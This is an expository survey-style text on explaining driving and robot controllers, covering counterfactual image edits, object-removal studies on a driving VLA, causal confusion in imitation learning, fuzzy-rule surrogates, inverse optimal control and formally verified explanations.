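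## What happens to the plan when an object is removed from the image?

To find out what an end-to-end planner would have done without a pedestrian, an engineer has to edit the camera image to show the same street with an empty crossing, because the planner has no object list from which to delete her.

Researchers can remove an object and measure how much the plan changes, or they can start with a different decision and search for the smallest meaningful change to the scene that would produce it. In computer vision, "counterfactual explanation" usually means the result of such a search.

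Jacob, Zablocki and colleagues, in *STEEX*, write the search as a minimisation. If xᴵ is the original image, M the model and y the decision we are asking about, the explanation is the image

$$x^{*}=\arg\min_{x}\;L_{\text{decision}}(M(x),y)+\lambda\,L_{\text{dist}}(x^{I},x)$$

The first term is small when the model makes decision y for the new image, the second is small when the two images are alike, and λ sets their relative weight.

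Suppose a network outputs "stop" behind another car at a red light. One edit turns the light green, which raises the probability of "go" to 0.90 at a distance of 0.5. Another edit also removes the car, which raises the probability to 0.99 at a distance of 2. Suppose each edit's total is the negative natural logarithm of the probability plus λ times the distance, and the edit with the lower total is chosen. If λ is 0.3, the totals are 0.26 and 0.61, so only the light changes. If λ is 0.01, the totals are 0.11 and 0.03, so the car is removed too. Which edit counts as the smallest change therefore depends partly on λ.

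The formula doesn't require a change that a person would notice. An unrestricted search over pixels tends to find an adversarial example, a faint pattern of noise that flips the decision but explains nothing about the street. Jacob and colleagues avoid this by adjusting the input code of a generator network instead of the pixels, which limits the search to images the network can produce. The edits then look like things that happen on a road, such as a traffic light changing colour. A heat map could highlight the same light but couldn't show that the decision depended on it being red.

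### Which road user made the driver stop?

Li, Chan and Chen (2020), in *Who Make Drivers Stop?*, used the simpler method of removing objects one at a time. They trained a network on Honda's recordings of human driving to predict from about a second of video whether the driver would go or stop, with yielding and swerving counted as stopping. When the network predicted "stop", they removed each tracked vehicle or pedestrian in turn from every frame and ran the network again. They identified the cause of the stop as the road user whose removal gave the highest score for "go".

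They remove an object by masking it in the image and deleting it from the list of tracked objects, rather than painting over it. This works because their network uses partial convolutions, layers that leave masked pixels out of their calculations. To prepare the network for missing objects, they removed a random object from clips in which the driver kept going and left the label at "go". They couldn't do the same with clips in which the driver stopped, because a driver waiting behind another car at a red light would still wait if that car vanished.

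The Honda data include labels for the road user that caused the stop. The scores below are percentages of correct answers, averaged over ten thresholds for how closely the predicted box must match the labelled one.

| Method | Crossing vehicle | Crossing pedestrian | Parked vehicle | Congestion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 15.1 | 7.1 | 6.4 | 5.5 |
| Prediction of where a driver would look | 16.8 | 8.9 | 10.0 | 21.3 |
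| Attention plus masking, after Kim and Canny | 41.9 | 21.5 | 34.6 | 62.7 |
| Object removal | 43.0 | 27.0 | 39.8 | 81.0 |

Removal did best in all four situations, but only narrowly for crossing vehicles. These figures measure how well each method agrees with people about why a human stopped. If the network predicted a stop for the wrong reason, a perfectly faithful removal test would identify that reason and score lower.

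In one of Li and colleagues' examples, the scores depended heavily on how people were removed from the image. A group was crossing, and every person in it got a high score, even though the car should still have stopped for the others if any one of them had been missing. Li and colleagues suspected that masking one person also weakened the network's features for the people beside them. When they instead painted each person out of the image and ran the same network without partial convolutions, the scores fell. The method also always picks the person with the highest score, so it cannot indicate that no single person was the cause.

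### Editing the scene until the decision changes

STEEX and two later methods, OCTET and SAFE, search for a minimal edit. They explain networks that label street scenes from the BDD100k dataset with the actions available to a car, such as moving forward or stopping, but do not steer a vehicle.

| Method | What it may alter | Main restriction |
|---|---|---|
| STEEX | The look of a whole class of things, such as all traffic lights | Every object keeps its place and outline |
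| OCTET | The position, size and look of single objects, including adding or removing them | The scene has to be rebuilt from 40 "blobs" |
| SAFE | Any pixels | A penalty for changes outside the region that Grad-CAM highlights |

STEEX divides the image into classes such as road, car and tree, and encodes the appearance of each class separately. For every classifier Jacob and colleagues tried, over 99.5% of the edited images produced the new decision. Typical edits changed the colour of a traffic light or switched the brake lights of the car ahead on or off.

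In one scene, the traffic light turned green and the brake lights went out at the same time, so it was unclear whether both changes were necessary. Jacob and colleagues therefore limited the search to traffic lights. A green light was enough to produce the decision "move forward", even though a stopped car blocked the way. In another test, they allowed changes only to buildings and found that green or red gleams on the facades could also flip the decision.

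Both results are useful warnings about the classifier, but they don't show what caused its original decision. A search that succeeds almost every time will find some edit to the buildings that changes the decision, even if the buildings played no part in the original one.

Because STEEX keeps the layout fixed, it can't show whether the distance to the next car matters. Zemni, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *OCTET*, use a generator that builds a scene from ellipses, or blobs. Each blob k has five numbers φ for its position, size, proportions and angle, and a list ψ that describes its look. With q marking the original values, the distance between two scenes is

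$$L_{\text{dist}}=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\lVert\varphi_k-\varphi_k^{q}\rVert_1+\lVert\psi_k-\psi_k^{q}\rVert_1$$

Adding up absolute differences favours edits that change a few things and leave the rest unchanged. A user can also restrict the search to one blob or to positions only.

OCTET's edits showed that the classifier's "forward" and "stop" decisions depended on the distance to the car in front as well as on its brake lights. The absence of a solid line on the road was crucial for turning left. Zemni and colleagues could also activate blobs that matched nothing in the original image. In one scene, adding another vehicle with its brake lights on made the classifier output "stop", which they hadn't expected and thought worth investigating.

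OCTET reconstructs a photograph from blobs before editing it, and the reconstruction is only approximate. Zemni and colleagues adjust the reconstruction so that the classifier's internal features stay close to those for the real photograph, but strictly speaking, the explanation still applies to the reconstruction.

A user study also tested whether OCTET's edits help people understand a classifier. Forty participants studied decisions by a "turn right" classifier that was deliberately flawed so that cars on the left also affected its output. Half of the participants also saw OCTET's edits. In a later quiz with new images and no edits, this group predicted the classifier's output correctly 70% of the time, compared with 52.5% for the others. When asked to describe the classifier, 65% of the group that had seen the edits used the word "left", a crude measure of whether they had noticed the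 flaw, and nobody in the other group did.

For SAFE, Samadi, Shirian and colleagues (2023), in *SAFE*, trained a generator with an extra penalty for changing pixels to which Grad-CAM assigns little importance. If s is the Grad-CAM map, x the original and x′ the edited image, the penalty is

$$L_{\text{fuse}}=\lVert(x-x')\odot(1-s)\rVert_1$$

SAFE's generator faded out the vehicle ahead to turn a "stop" into a "go". In another scene, it faded out a pedestrian and a yellow vehicle and changed a street sign into a green traffic light. About 94% of the edits led to the intended decision, compared with 97% for STEEX and 96% for OCTET. On a standard measure of realism, where lower is better, SAFE scored 28, OCTET 55 and STEEX 61. The OCTET and STEEX realism scores are only loosely comparable with SAFE's because they come from the earlier papers, which used images twice as wide and twice as high.

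The edits also can't confirm that the Grad-CAM map was right, because the map determined where they were made. If Grad-CAM missed the true cause, the penalty would make the generator less likely to change it.

Generated scenes can also break the rules of the road. In *Counterfactual Explainer Framework for Deep Reinforcement Learning Models Using Policy Distillation*, Samadi, Koufos and colleagues (2023) tried an existing generator on a simulated motorway, and it placed vehicles off the road. When a controller uses several past frames, the edited vehicles must also move plausibly from one frame to the next. They instead trained a small surrogate model on the list of vehicles and used it to search for a counterfactual. They then checked whether the same change also altered the original controller's action, because the surrogate may have learned a different rule.

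### Three thousand removals from Alpamayo's camera view

In *What Do They See?*, Panda, Maia and colleagues (2026) edited the images given to Alpamayo 1, an NVIDIA driving VLA that plans a trajectory, and measured how far the plan moved. They call this method Counterfactual Vision Action Analysis (CVAA).

Alpamayo has three main parts. A vision encoder turns the camera images into tokens, the units that a language model processes. Cosmos-Reason, a vision-language model, takes these tokens and the car's recent motion, and writes the reasoning and then a coarse trajectory. A trajectory expert produces the final plan by flow matching, which starts from random noise and gradually turns it into a path. Because of the random start, the same input can lead to different plans. *Alpamayo-R1* represents the path as 64 pairs of acceleration and curvature, which keeps it within what a car can physically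 do. The paper reports a total computing time of 99 milliseconds.

Panda and colleagues selected the front-camera image with the most detected objects in each nuScenes recording. They kept 210 scenes with 6 to 32 objects each. One program detected the objects and another traced their outlines. Google's Gemini image tool then replaced one object at a time with realistic background. The resulting dataset, Counter-nuScenes, has 3,062 pairs of original and edited images.

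For each image, they averaged K sampled trajectories p and measured the distance between the two averages:

$$\bar p=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}p_k,\qquad \mathrm{AD}=\mathrm{ADE}\bigl(\bar p^{\,\text{edited}},\,\bar p^{\,\text{original}}\bigr)$$

This average deviation (AD) shows how much a removal moved the plan, whether or not the new plan was better.

| Removed object | Number of removals | Average shift | Share that ranked first in their scene |
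|---|---|---|---|
| Bus | 47 | 0.66 m | 19.1% |
| Fire hydrant | 17 | 0.54 m | 0% |
| Truck | 183 | 0.51 m | 16.4% |
| Traffic light | 531 | 0.48 m | 7.7% |
| Person | 604 | 0.46 m | 7.9% |
| Bicycle | 28 | 0.40 m | 3.6% |
| Car | 1,566 | 0.35 m | 5.0% |

Traffic lights ranked above people and cars despite their small size in the image, which fits their importance on the road. Fire hydrants also ranked above people, but there were only 17 of them. Larger objects tended to have larger effects. The top-ranked object in a scene covered about 38,700 pixels on average, and the next one about 13,900. Large objects are often close, so they ought to matter, but removing them also means repainting more of the image, and the study can't separate these two effects.

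Panda and colleagues could identify the colour of only 119 traffic lights. Removing a red one moved the plan by 0.76 metres on average, compared with 0.23 metres for a green one. The natural explanation is that a red light gives the planner a reason to stop, so removing it frees the car to go. Their explanation is that a car waiting at a red light has a more constrained and predictable trajectory, so removing any object there shifts the plan more. An easy way to tell these explanations apart would be to remove a parked car or a tree from the red-light scenes and check whether the plan also moves more than usual.

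Some rankings were strange. A tennis racket had the largest effect in one scene, and in another a pedestrian who had already crossed ranked above one who was stepping into the car's path. Panda and colleagues also compared the plans with the human driver's recorded trajectory. In 49.3% of cases, removing an object brought the model's best trajectory closer to it. They see this as evidence that the model uses the whole scene instead of tracking the most safety-critical road user. But random changes would also produce a figure near 50%. The size of the shift also didn't predict whether accuracy would improve (correlation 0.03).

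Some exceptions look too large to be chance. In one scene, removing either of two cars cut the error by about two metres or more, so the model may have relied on them too heavily.

### How much of the shift is chance?

Panda and colleagues ran the experiment three times with different random seeds, which determine the noise the trajectory expert starts from. Only 39.7% of the objects in a scene's top three stayed in the top three, and only 14.6% kept the same rank. (The paper's text mistakenly gives 14.6% for staying in the top three, but its table has the right figures.) On average, an object's best and worst ranks were 4.7 places apart.

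The rankings are more consistent than chance. Scenes have about 15 objects on average, and three random rankings of 15 objects would put an object's best and worst ranks about 7.5 places apart. Still, an investigator who asked which object moved a particular plan would often get a different answer with a different seed.

CVAA compares each edited image with the original but doesn't report a noise floor, meaning how far the average trajectory moves when the unedited image is run again with a new seed. Lusvarghi and Gozalvez set a similar floor for PlanT 2.0. For half of the removed cars, the shift was between 5 and 39 centimetres, and without a floor nobody can tell how many of these cars affected the plan. Using the same seed for both images would cancel some of the randomness, but the unstable rankings suggest that much of it would remain. Manalu and colleagues, who remove objects to test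 a model's written reasons, at least have the effect of blanking the cameras as an upper reference point.

The absence of a floor also affects another of the study's findings. In 148 of the 210 scenes, the largest shift was more than two standard deviations above the scene's average, which Panda and colleagues describe as widespread dominance by a single object. But the largest of 15 values is bound to be well above their average, especially when most are small and a few are large. A different object could have the largest shift in every run without changing this statistic much.

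Panda and colleagues also used unusual inputs. They blanked every camera except the front one and supplied a single still image instead of the usual sequence. This isolates the front view and avoids painting the same object out of a whole sequence, but it undercuts the main advantage of realistic inpainting, which is to keep the input close to what the model normally receives. It may also explain some of the odd rankings, because a still image gives few clues about whether a pedestrian is stepping onto the road or leaving it.

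In a simulator, researchers can remove an object without inpainting the image. Lusvarghi and Gozalvez chose CARLA partly because it lets them remove one object and keep the rest of the scene unchanged. Researchers could also check the inpainting by painting a car out of a simulated image and comparing the resulting plan with the plan for the same scene rendered without the car.

### Following a removal through the network

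Panda and colleagues also compared Alpamayo's internal states for each pair of images. They measured the difference as one minus the cosine similarity, which is zero if two states point in the same direction and grows as the angle between them widens.

In the vision encoder, the differences at the object's position were around 10⁻⁷ and negative. Panda and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the painted-in background is more uniform than the object it replaced. But a cosine can't be greater than 1, so the true difference can't be negative, and values that small look like rounding errors. If so, they found no change in the encoder where the object had been, even though all image information passes through it. They may have read the wrong positions.

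In the language model, the differences stayed close to zero for the first 15 of 36 layers and then grew. By the last layer they were about 0.06 for buses and 0.02 for trucks, but still near zero for cars and bicycles. Removing a bus also changed the states for other parts of the image, so the model seems to reinterpret the surroundings when a large vehicle is removed.

The expected route to the trajectory expert is the last token in the sequence, which summarises the scene. Panda and colleagues sorted the removals by whether this token changed more or less than the median, and whether the accuracy of the plan did:

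| | Accuracy changed little | Accuracy changed a lot |
|---|---|---|
| Last token changed little | 33.1% ("transparent") | 16.9% ("silent") |
| Last token changed a lot | 16.9% ("decoupled") | 33.0% ("coupled") |

If the token and the plan were unrelated, each group would contain 25% of the cases, so the token does carry some of the influence. In the silent group, the plan shifted by up to 1.18 metres although the token hardly changed. Panda and colleagues conclude that these effects bypassed the token. They also report that the trajectory expert greatly amplifies small differences, in some silent cases by a factor of more than 1,000, so the influence may instead have passed through the token as a very small change. Chance could also explain these cases, because the grouping depends on the best of several random trajectories, and one lucky sample can make the accuracy appear to change.

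Researchers could separate the first two explanations by copying the last token's state from the edited run into the original run and checking whether the trajectory moves. If it does, the influence went through that token. Panda and colleagues' comparisons don't include this step, and they acknowledge that their measurements can't identify which computations caused a change in the plan.

### Adding objects to an empty street

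Choosing the most crowded moment of each recording makes it likely that several objects support the same action. Panda and colleagues give the example of a person on a crossing and two red lights, each a reason for the car to stop. These causes are redundant, so removing any one of them may not change the plan.

*Self-Supervised Relevance Modelling in Autonomous Driving via Counterfactual Analysis* (Lusvarghi, Gozalvez and Urbano Hidalgo, 2026) reverses the procedure by starting from an empty road and adding one object at a time. In its example, a car waits to turn left while two others approach. Removing only one of them still doesn't let the car turn, so removal would rate both as irrelevant. Adding either one to the empty junction makes the car stop, so this method rates both as relevant.

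Lusvarghi and colleagues tested this with Autoware's planner at a simulated T-junction, feeding it object data directly. A car crossing the planner's path shifted the plan by an average of 6.1 metres over five seconds. A car that stopped to give way did not shift it at all, although human annotators of an earlier dataset had marked a vehicle in that situation as important. The researchers then trained a surrogate model on 10,000 such scenes to predict each object's effect. It takes 0.9 milliseconds per object and has a typical error of about half a metre, but it was trained only on this junction.

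Applying the same idea to camera images would require painting out every object except one, up to 31 removals in Panda and colleagues' busiest scenes. The resulting nearly empty street might be unusual for the model. Adding objects one at a time also misses those that matter only in combination. If a parked van forces the planner into the opposite lane, an oncoming car there is a good reason to wait, but the same car on an otherwise empty street would score zero.

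## How can a run of actions be explained when each depends on the last?

Painting a pedestrian out of the current image shows what the planner would do without her in that frame, but not why the car was already slowing when the camera took the picture. Many controllers take current speed or earlier frames as inputs, and every controller's past actions affect what its sensors measure now. An explanation of one instant can therefore be faithful and still leave out whatever started the manoeuvre.

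### A brake light mistaken for a cause

Imitation learning trains a network to copy what an expert did in recorded situations. De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, give a hypothetical example of how this can go wrong. Two networks learn to drive from the same recordings of the road and dashboard, but one has the dashboard masked. The dashboard has a light that comes on when the driver brakes. The network that sees the light learns to brake only when it is on, and it drives badly because it has mistaken an effect of braking for the cause.

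The mistake improves the network's predictions during training because the previous state and action influence both the current inputs and the expert's next action. A driver who was braking a moment ago is probably still braking, so the light predicts braking well. This is also true in recordings the network has never seen, so testing on held-out data won't expose the problem. The problem appears when the network's own actions start to determine whether the light is on.

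Suppose an engineer computes an attribution for a frame in the middle of a stop. It attributes the braking mostly to the car's brake light, which is correct because the network does rely on that light. But this only explains that the car is braking because it was already braking, and the explanation would be the same for every earlier frame back to the start of the stop. Only the frame in which the braking began can show what triggered it.

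De Haan and colleagues produced the effect deliberately by adding the expert's previous action to the inputs in several simple control tasks and video games. In Pong, the network with the extra input predicted the expert's moves better on held-out recordings but scored worse when it played. They also cite results from other researchers who trained two driving networks in the video game GTA V, one with the car's past positions and one without:

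| | With motion history | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error on held-out recordings (perplexity) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 144.92 | 268.95 |
| Interventions | 2.94 | 1.30 |
| Collisions | 6.49 | 3.38 |

The spread in the collision counts is wide, but all three driving measures point the same way.

To repair such a controller, de Haan and colleagues train one network that can run with any subset of its n inputs switched off, which gives 2ⁿ candidate controllers. They then search for the best subset by letting candidates act and comparing their rewards, or by asking the expert what to do in states where the candidates disagree most. In *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023) vary the starting state to learn which inputs to mask, without using rewards or querying an expert.

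Researchers still disagree about what causes these failures. According to *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026), some attribute them instead to covariate shift, in which the controller's own errors lead it into situations that the recordings don't cover. The same paper adds that no remedy for one form of the problem has yet been shown to work for another. Perturbation can settle part of the question for a particular controller. If switching off the brake light in a recorded frame changes the action, the controller depends on the light, whatever causes its bad driving.

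### Planners that drive by momentum

One form of causal confusion is the inertia problem, in which a network that receives the car's speed learns that a stopped car stays stopped. Another is the copycat problem, in which a network that receives past observations learns to repeat its last action. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) addresses the copycat problem.

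Both are hard to spot in the usual tests of end-to-end planners. *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (2023) found that a planner can match the best published results on nuScenes using only the car's own motion state. *Physics-Grounded Causal Auditing of End-to-End Driving Planners* (2026) concludes that a low open-loop error is weak evidence that a planner uses the scene at all. The problem also appears in newer designs. *Perceives but Doesn't Brake* (2026) reports that removing the motion history from one driving VLA shifted its planned speed about ten times as much as blanking the cameras did.

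To detect this, an attribution has to include speed and past positions among the inputs it scores. Even that may not be enough. In *End-to-end Autonomous Vehicle Following System using Monocular Fisheye Camera* (2025), a vehicle-following network inferred its own past motion from how irrelevant features shifted between frames. If a pixel map for such a network highlights a kerb, the network may be using the kerb to estimate its speed. Replacing the earlier frames with copies of the current one would remove the motion cue while keeping every object in its current position.

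Designers have tried to weaken the shortcut. According to *Prioritizing Perception-Guided Self-Supervision* (2025), ChauffeurNet, an early imitation-learning planner, was trained with the car's past motion randomly dropped. In experiments by de Haan and colleagues, their search for the right inputs did significantly better than random dropping. *Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status* (2025) splits the planner into one part that reasons from the scene and another that reasons from the car's motion.

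### Small errors that grow

Feedback also causes problems for surrogate models. Suppose a robot's distance from its path grows by 10% per step unless the robot steers. The controller removes 15% of the distance at each step, so the distance shrinks by 5%. A surrogate removes only 9%, so the distance grows by 1%. When the robot is 10 centimetres off its path, the two steering corrections differ by 6 millimetres. After 50 steps, the robot would be about 0.8 centimetres from the path under the controller, but about 16 centimetres away under the surrogate.

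Yin, Lam and Watson (2026), in *Explainable Control Framework (XCF) based on Fuzzy Model-Agnostic Explanation*, fit a surrogate that is meant to reproduce the motion as well as the individual actions. It consists of fuzzy rules, such as "IF the angle is low AND the speed is high, THEN the force is …". A fuzzy rule can apply partially. Each word, such as "low", has a centre c, and a value x counts as low to the degree e^(−(x−c)²). Multiplying these degrees gives the strength of the rule. The THEN part of rule n is a linear formula fₙ, and the surrogate's output is the average of all the formulas, weighted by each rule's share ωₙ of the total strength:

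$$\hat u(x)=\sum_{n=1}^{N}\omega_n(x)\,f_n(x),\qquad f_n(x)=a_n^0+a_n^1x_1+\dots+a_n^Dx_D$$

The fitting has three stages. In stage 1, the rules learn to match the controller's actions u near the starting state, which minimises the squared error L_local. In stage 2, samples from the whole range of states join the data with a weight of λ. In stage 3, the surrogate controls a simulation of the system, and the fit also penalises any difference between its trajectory x̂(t) and the controller's trajectory x(t):

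$$L_2=(1-\lambda)L_{\text{local}}+\lambda L_{\text{global}},\qquad L_3=\Bigl(1-\sum_d\lambda_d\Bigr)L_{\text{local}}+\sum_d\lambda_d\sum_t\bigl(x_d(t)-\hat x_d(t)\bigr)^2$$

Yin and colleagues tested this on a simulated pendulum balanced on a cart, averaging over 50 starting states. The controller often applies forces in the thousands.

| Surrogate | Error in the force | Error in the angle over the run |
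|---|---|---|
| Fitted to the whole range of states | 102.6 | 0.0228 |
| After stage 1 | 5.0 | 0.0247 |
| After stage 2 | 8.2 | 0.0034 |
| After stage 3 | 2.5 | 0.0012 |

After stage 1, the local surrogate is about 20 times as accurate as the general one near the starting state, but its motion is slightly worse because the pendulum soon leaves the region where the rules fit well. Stage 2 makes the individual forces less accurate but cuts the error in the motion by a factor of seven. An engineer who chose between these two surrogates by local error alone would have picked the wrong one.

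Yin and colleagues then compared their method with LIME and SHAP on a Turtlebot, a small wheeled robot. A graph neural network trained by reinforcement learning drives it past three obstacles to a target. They explained how sharply the robot turns, measured as the difference between its two wheel speeds, using five quantities: the distance and angle to the target, the distance and angle to the nearest obstacle, and the robot's speed. They used 100 positions from each of the four maps.

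| Map | Faithfulness: SHAP | LIME | Fuzzy rules | Surrogate fit (R²): LIME | Fuzzy rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.540 | 0.452 | 0.615 | 0.235 | 0.743 |
| 2 | 0.578 | 0.519 | 0.665 | 0.294 | 0.802 |
| 3 | 0.590 | 0.478 | 0.609 | 0.277 | 0.786 |
| 4 | 0.543 | 0.470 | 0.658 | 0.280 | 0.753 |

Faithfulness here is the correlation between the scores and an estimate of how much each quantity changes the output. The fuzzy rules scored highest on every map, though their lead over SHAP on map 3 is small compared with the spread between positions. Their clearest advantage is over LIME's linear model, which accounts for less than 30% of the variation in turning. On a third measure, whether the scores rank the quantities in the right order, every method scored about 0.6, compared with 0.5 for getting half of the neighbouring pairs right.

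These comparisons have two weaknesses. The faithfulness estimate uses a regression fitted to the controller's outputs, so it is only as accurate as that regression. Yin and colleagues report the error in the motion only for the pendulum, so we don't know whether the Turtlebot surrogate would steer the robot along the same path as the controller.

They also explained one obstacle-avoidance run in two phases, with separate rules for each. While the robot was passing the obstacle, the angles to the obstacle and the target had the highest scores (0.074 and 0.071). After the robot had passed it, the score for the obstacle's angle fell to 0.001, and the distance and angle to the target had the highest scores. A single explanation for the whole run would have obscured this change.

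The rules don't always support Yin and colleagues' summary that the robot consistently turns harder the closer the obstacle is to its forward direction. When the target is nearly straight ahead, the rules give a lower turning strength for a low obstacle angle (0.340) than for a medium one (0.360). The rules also summarise a phase that the researchers chose by looking at the trajectory, and they don't show what made the controller switch from one pattern to the other.

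### Which costs would make these actions optimal?

A run of actions can also be explained as a compromise between effort and accuracy. A robot may return to its path slowly to save effort or quickly to put accuracy first. *eXplainable AI for data driven control* (Porcari, Materassi and Formentin, 2025) recovers this trade-off from the motion, a problem known as inverse optimal control.

They begin by approximating the system around the trajectory with a linear model, in which the state x and action u determine the next state through two matrices, A and B. They then assume that the controller behaves as if it were minimising a cost:

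$$\min_u\sum_{k=1}^{N-1}\bigl(x(k)^\top Q\,x(k)+u(k)^\top R\,u(k)\bigr),\qquad x(k+1)=Ax(k)+Bu(k)$$

Q sets the penalty for errors in the state, and R sets the penalty for effort. An engineer normally picks Q and R and computes the actions from them, but this method starts with known actions and searches for Q and R.

In one dimension, suppose that x is a robot's distance from its path, each action simply adds to x, and R is 1. Over a long run, the optimal action removes half the distance at each step if Q is 1/2, and a tenth of it if Q is 1/90. How quickly the robot returns to its path therefore shows how heavily error is weighted relative to effort. Only the ratio of Q to R matters, because doubling both would leave the actions unchanged.

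In general, the method uses a condition that every optimal run must satisfy. A vector λ(k) tracks how much a small change in the state at step k would add to the remaining cost:

$$\lambda(k)=A^\top\lambda(k+1)+Q\,x(k),\qquad u(k)=-R^{-1}B^\top\lambda(k+1),\qquad \lambda(N)=0$$

These equations predict a complete trajectory for any candidate Q and R. The method picks the pair that minimizes the total squared distance between the predicted trajectories and the M recorded ones.

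Porcari and colleagues tested the method on a predictive controller, which plans a fixed number of steps ahead, carries out the first step and plans again. They knew that its cost function gave weights of 0.3 and 0.1 to errors in the two state variables and 1 to effort. From 30 runs of a controller that planned ten steps ahead, the method estimated the error weights as 0.265 and 0.112, close to the real values. When the controller planned only five steps ahead, the estimates were 0.014 and 0.041.

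The short-sighted controller acted as if errors hardly mattered, and as if the second variable mattered more than the first, although its code specified the opposite. Simulated runs with the recovered weights matched its motion better than runs with the weights in the code. The recovered weights are a better guide to how the robot will move, although the code is still the better source for what the software computes.

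The answer also depends on the form the weights may take. For a pendulum near its upright position, the method gave weights of 11.7 for the angle and 28.3 for the angular speed, plus a term that links the two. Without the linking term, the weights became 63.9 and 49.0, so the angle counted for more than the speed. Porcari and colleagues prefer the version with the linking term because it reproduces the motion more closely.

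Like LIME, the method relies on a linear approximation that holds only near the situation being explained. Porcari and colleagues leave strongly nonlinear systems, large numbers of state variables and real-time use to future work. Cost weights can explain why a robot swerved gently instead of sharply, but not which obstacle it swerved for, because they don't refer to anything in the scene.

### Inputs that provably fix the actions

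LIME, SHAP and the fuzzy rules all work from samples, so the controller might behave differently on an input that nobody tried. Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2023), in *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems*, instead look for a set of inputs that guarantees the action. If the network N chose action a for the input values v, a set E of inputs is an explanation if

$$\forall x:\quad \bigl(x_i=v_i\ \text{for all } i\in E\bigr)\;\Rightarrow\; N(x)=a$$

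A set of inputs E explains an action if the action stays the same whenever the inputs in E keep their values, whatever values the other inputs take. The complete set of inputs is always an explanation, so the aim is to find a small one. An explanation is minimal if removing any input from it breaks the guarantee, and minimum if no other explanation has fewer inputs.

When a car faces both a red light and a pedestrian, each is a minimum explanation under this definition, because either alone guarantees that the car stops. The algorithm returns only one of them, so a reader shouldn't conclude that the other was irrelevant.

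For a run of k steps, an explanation is a list of sets, E₁ to E_k, one per step. The definition adds a transition relation T, which states which states can follow which. If s holds the recorded states and a the recorded actions, the condition is

$$\forall x_1,\dots,x_k:\quad \begin{cases}x_i \text{ matches } s_i \text{ on every input in } E_i & (i\le k)\\ T \text{ lets } x_{i+1} \text{ follow } x_i \text{ after action } N(x_i) & (i<k)\end{cases}\;\Rightarrow\; N(x_i)=a_i \text{ for all } i$$

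The transition relation can make explanations much shorter. If an input can't change between two steps, fixing it at the first step also fixes it at the second. In one of Bassan and colleagues' examples, an agent moves across a grid for eight steps and receives eight inputs at each step. Fixing five of these 64 values guarantees the whole route. The five are some of the position readings at the start and one sensor reading at step six.

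A program called a verifier checks each candidate set. It either finds an input that changes an action or proves that none exists. The time this takes can grow exponentially with the size of the network, so Bassan and colleagues compared four ways to organise the search:

- All at once: join k copies of the network into one large network and explain that.
- Separately: explain each step without regard to the others, then put the results together. This is fast, but it ignores the transition relation, so the combined set may be larger than necessary.
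- Forwards: fix every input at every step, then free as many as possible at step 1, then at step 2, and so on. Since all later steps are still fixed, the only action that can change first is the one at the current step, so the verifier needs just one copy of the network.
- Backwards: find small sets of inputs whose change could alter an action, and check against the earlier steps whether that change could really occur. Every explanation must contain at least one input from each such set, so the smallest collection that does this is a minimum explanation.

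They tested these methods on 647 runs of up to eight steps by simulated Turtlebot controllers, with a time limit of three hours per step in the run. The times and sizes below are averages over the runs that finished.

| Goal | Search | Time | Inputs in the explanation | Runs solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | All at once | 1,084 s | 6 | 91.2% |
| | Separately (no guarantee) | 1 s | 24 | 100% |
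| | Forwards | 764 s | 6 | 97.1% |
| Minimum | All at once | 2,228 s | 6 | 27.1% |
| | Separately (no guarantee) | 77 s | 17 | 100% |
| | Forwards | 637 s | 6 | 28.8% |
| | Backwards | 267 s | 5 | 96.8% |

The backward search finds a provably smallest explanation for nearly every run. It takes four and a half minutes on average, which is fast enough for an investigation but too slow to use while the robot is moving.

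Bassan and colleagues also used LIME and SHAP to choose sets of inputs of the same size and checked whether those sets guaranteed the actions. For a single Turtlebot step, 20% of LIME's sets and 23% of SHAP's did. For two or more steps, the share never exceeded about 2%. The test is demanding because the smallest possible set leaves no room for a wrong choice, and neither method is designed to find guarantees. Still, the results show that an engineer can't assume the top few inputs on a LIME or SHAP list are enough to guarantee the robot's action.

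The proof covers every input value in the permitted range, which sampling cannot do, but it is for a small network with nine inputs (seven lidar distances, and the angle and distance to the target), two layers of 32 neurons and three possible actions. It also depends on transition rules that Bassan and colleagues wrote by hand. These assume that every step except perhaps the last is a 30-degree turn on the spot, so each lidar reading moves to the neighbouring position. If a person walked past during the turn, the readings would change in a way the rules exclude, and the guarantee would no longer apply.

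The permitted range can also be too wide. It includes combinations of lidar readings that no real room would produce. Because the explanation must hold for those too, it may list more inputs than the robot's real surroundings require. The proof can't show whether a lidar reading was wrong, because it starts from the numbers that reach the network.

### Causes of an action and causes of its result

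An input can determine a robot's action without affecting the outcome. Suppose a delivery robot turns left at a fork because of a sign, and would choose at random without it. The sign raises the probability of turning left from 0.5 to 1. If both corridors take equally long, the sign doesn't affect the arrival time. If the right-hand corridor takes 20 seconds longer, reading the sign saves 10 seconds on average.

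*A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* separates these questions for controllers trained by reinforcement learning, which learn by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. Such a controller, or policy π, gives each action a in state s a probability. The framework applies the usual Shapley formula to three different quantities, each computed with only the inputs in a set C known:

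$$\text{behaviour: } \mathbb{E}\bigl[\pi(S,a)\mid S^C=s^C\bigr],\qquad \text{outcome: } \mathbb{E}_\mu\bigl[G\mid s\bigr],\qquad \text{prediction: } \mathbb{E}\bigl[\hat v(S)\mid S^C=s^C\bigr]$$

Behaviour is the probability that the controller takes the action, averaged over the states S it visits that match the known inputs. Outcome is the total future reward G under a modified policy μ, which acts without the missing inputs in this one state and normally everywhere else. Prediction is the controller's own estimate v̂ of its future reward, which may be wrong. The paper argues that earlier applications of Shapley values to reinforcement learning often confused these three quantities, and that none explained outcomes in this sense.

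The averages include only states that the controller visits, which avoids impossible inputs. But as with other conditional Shapley values, an input that the controller does not use can receive credit because it is correlated with one that the controller does use.

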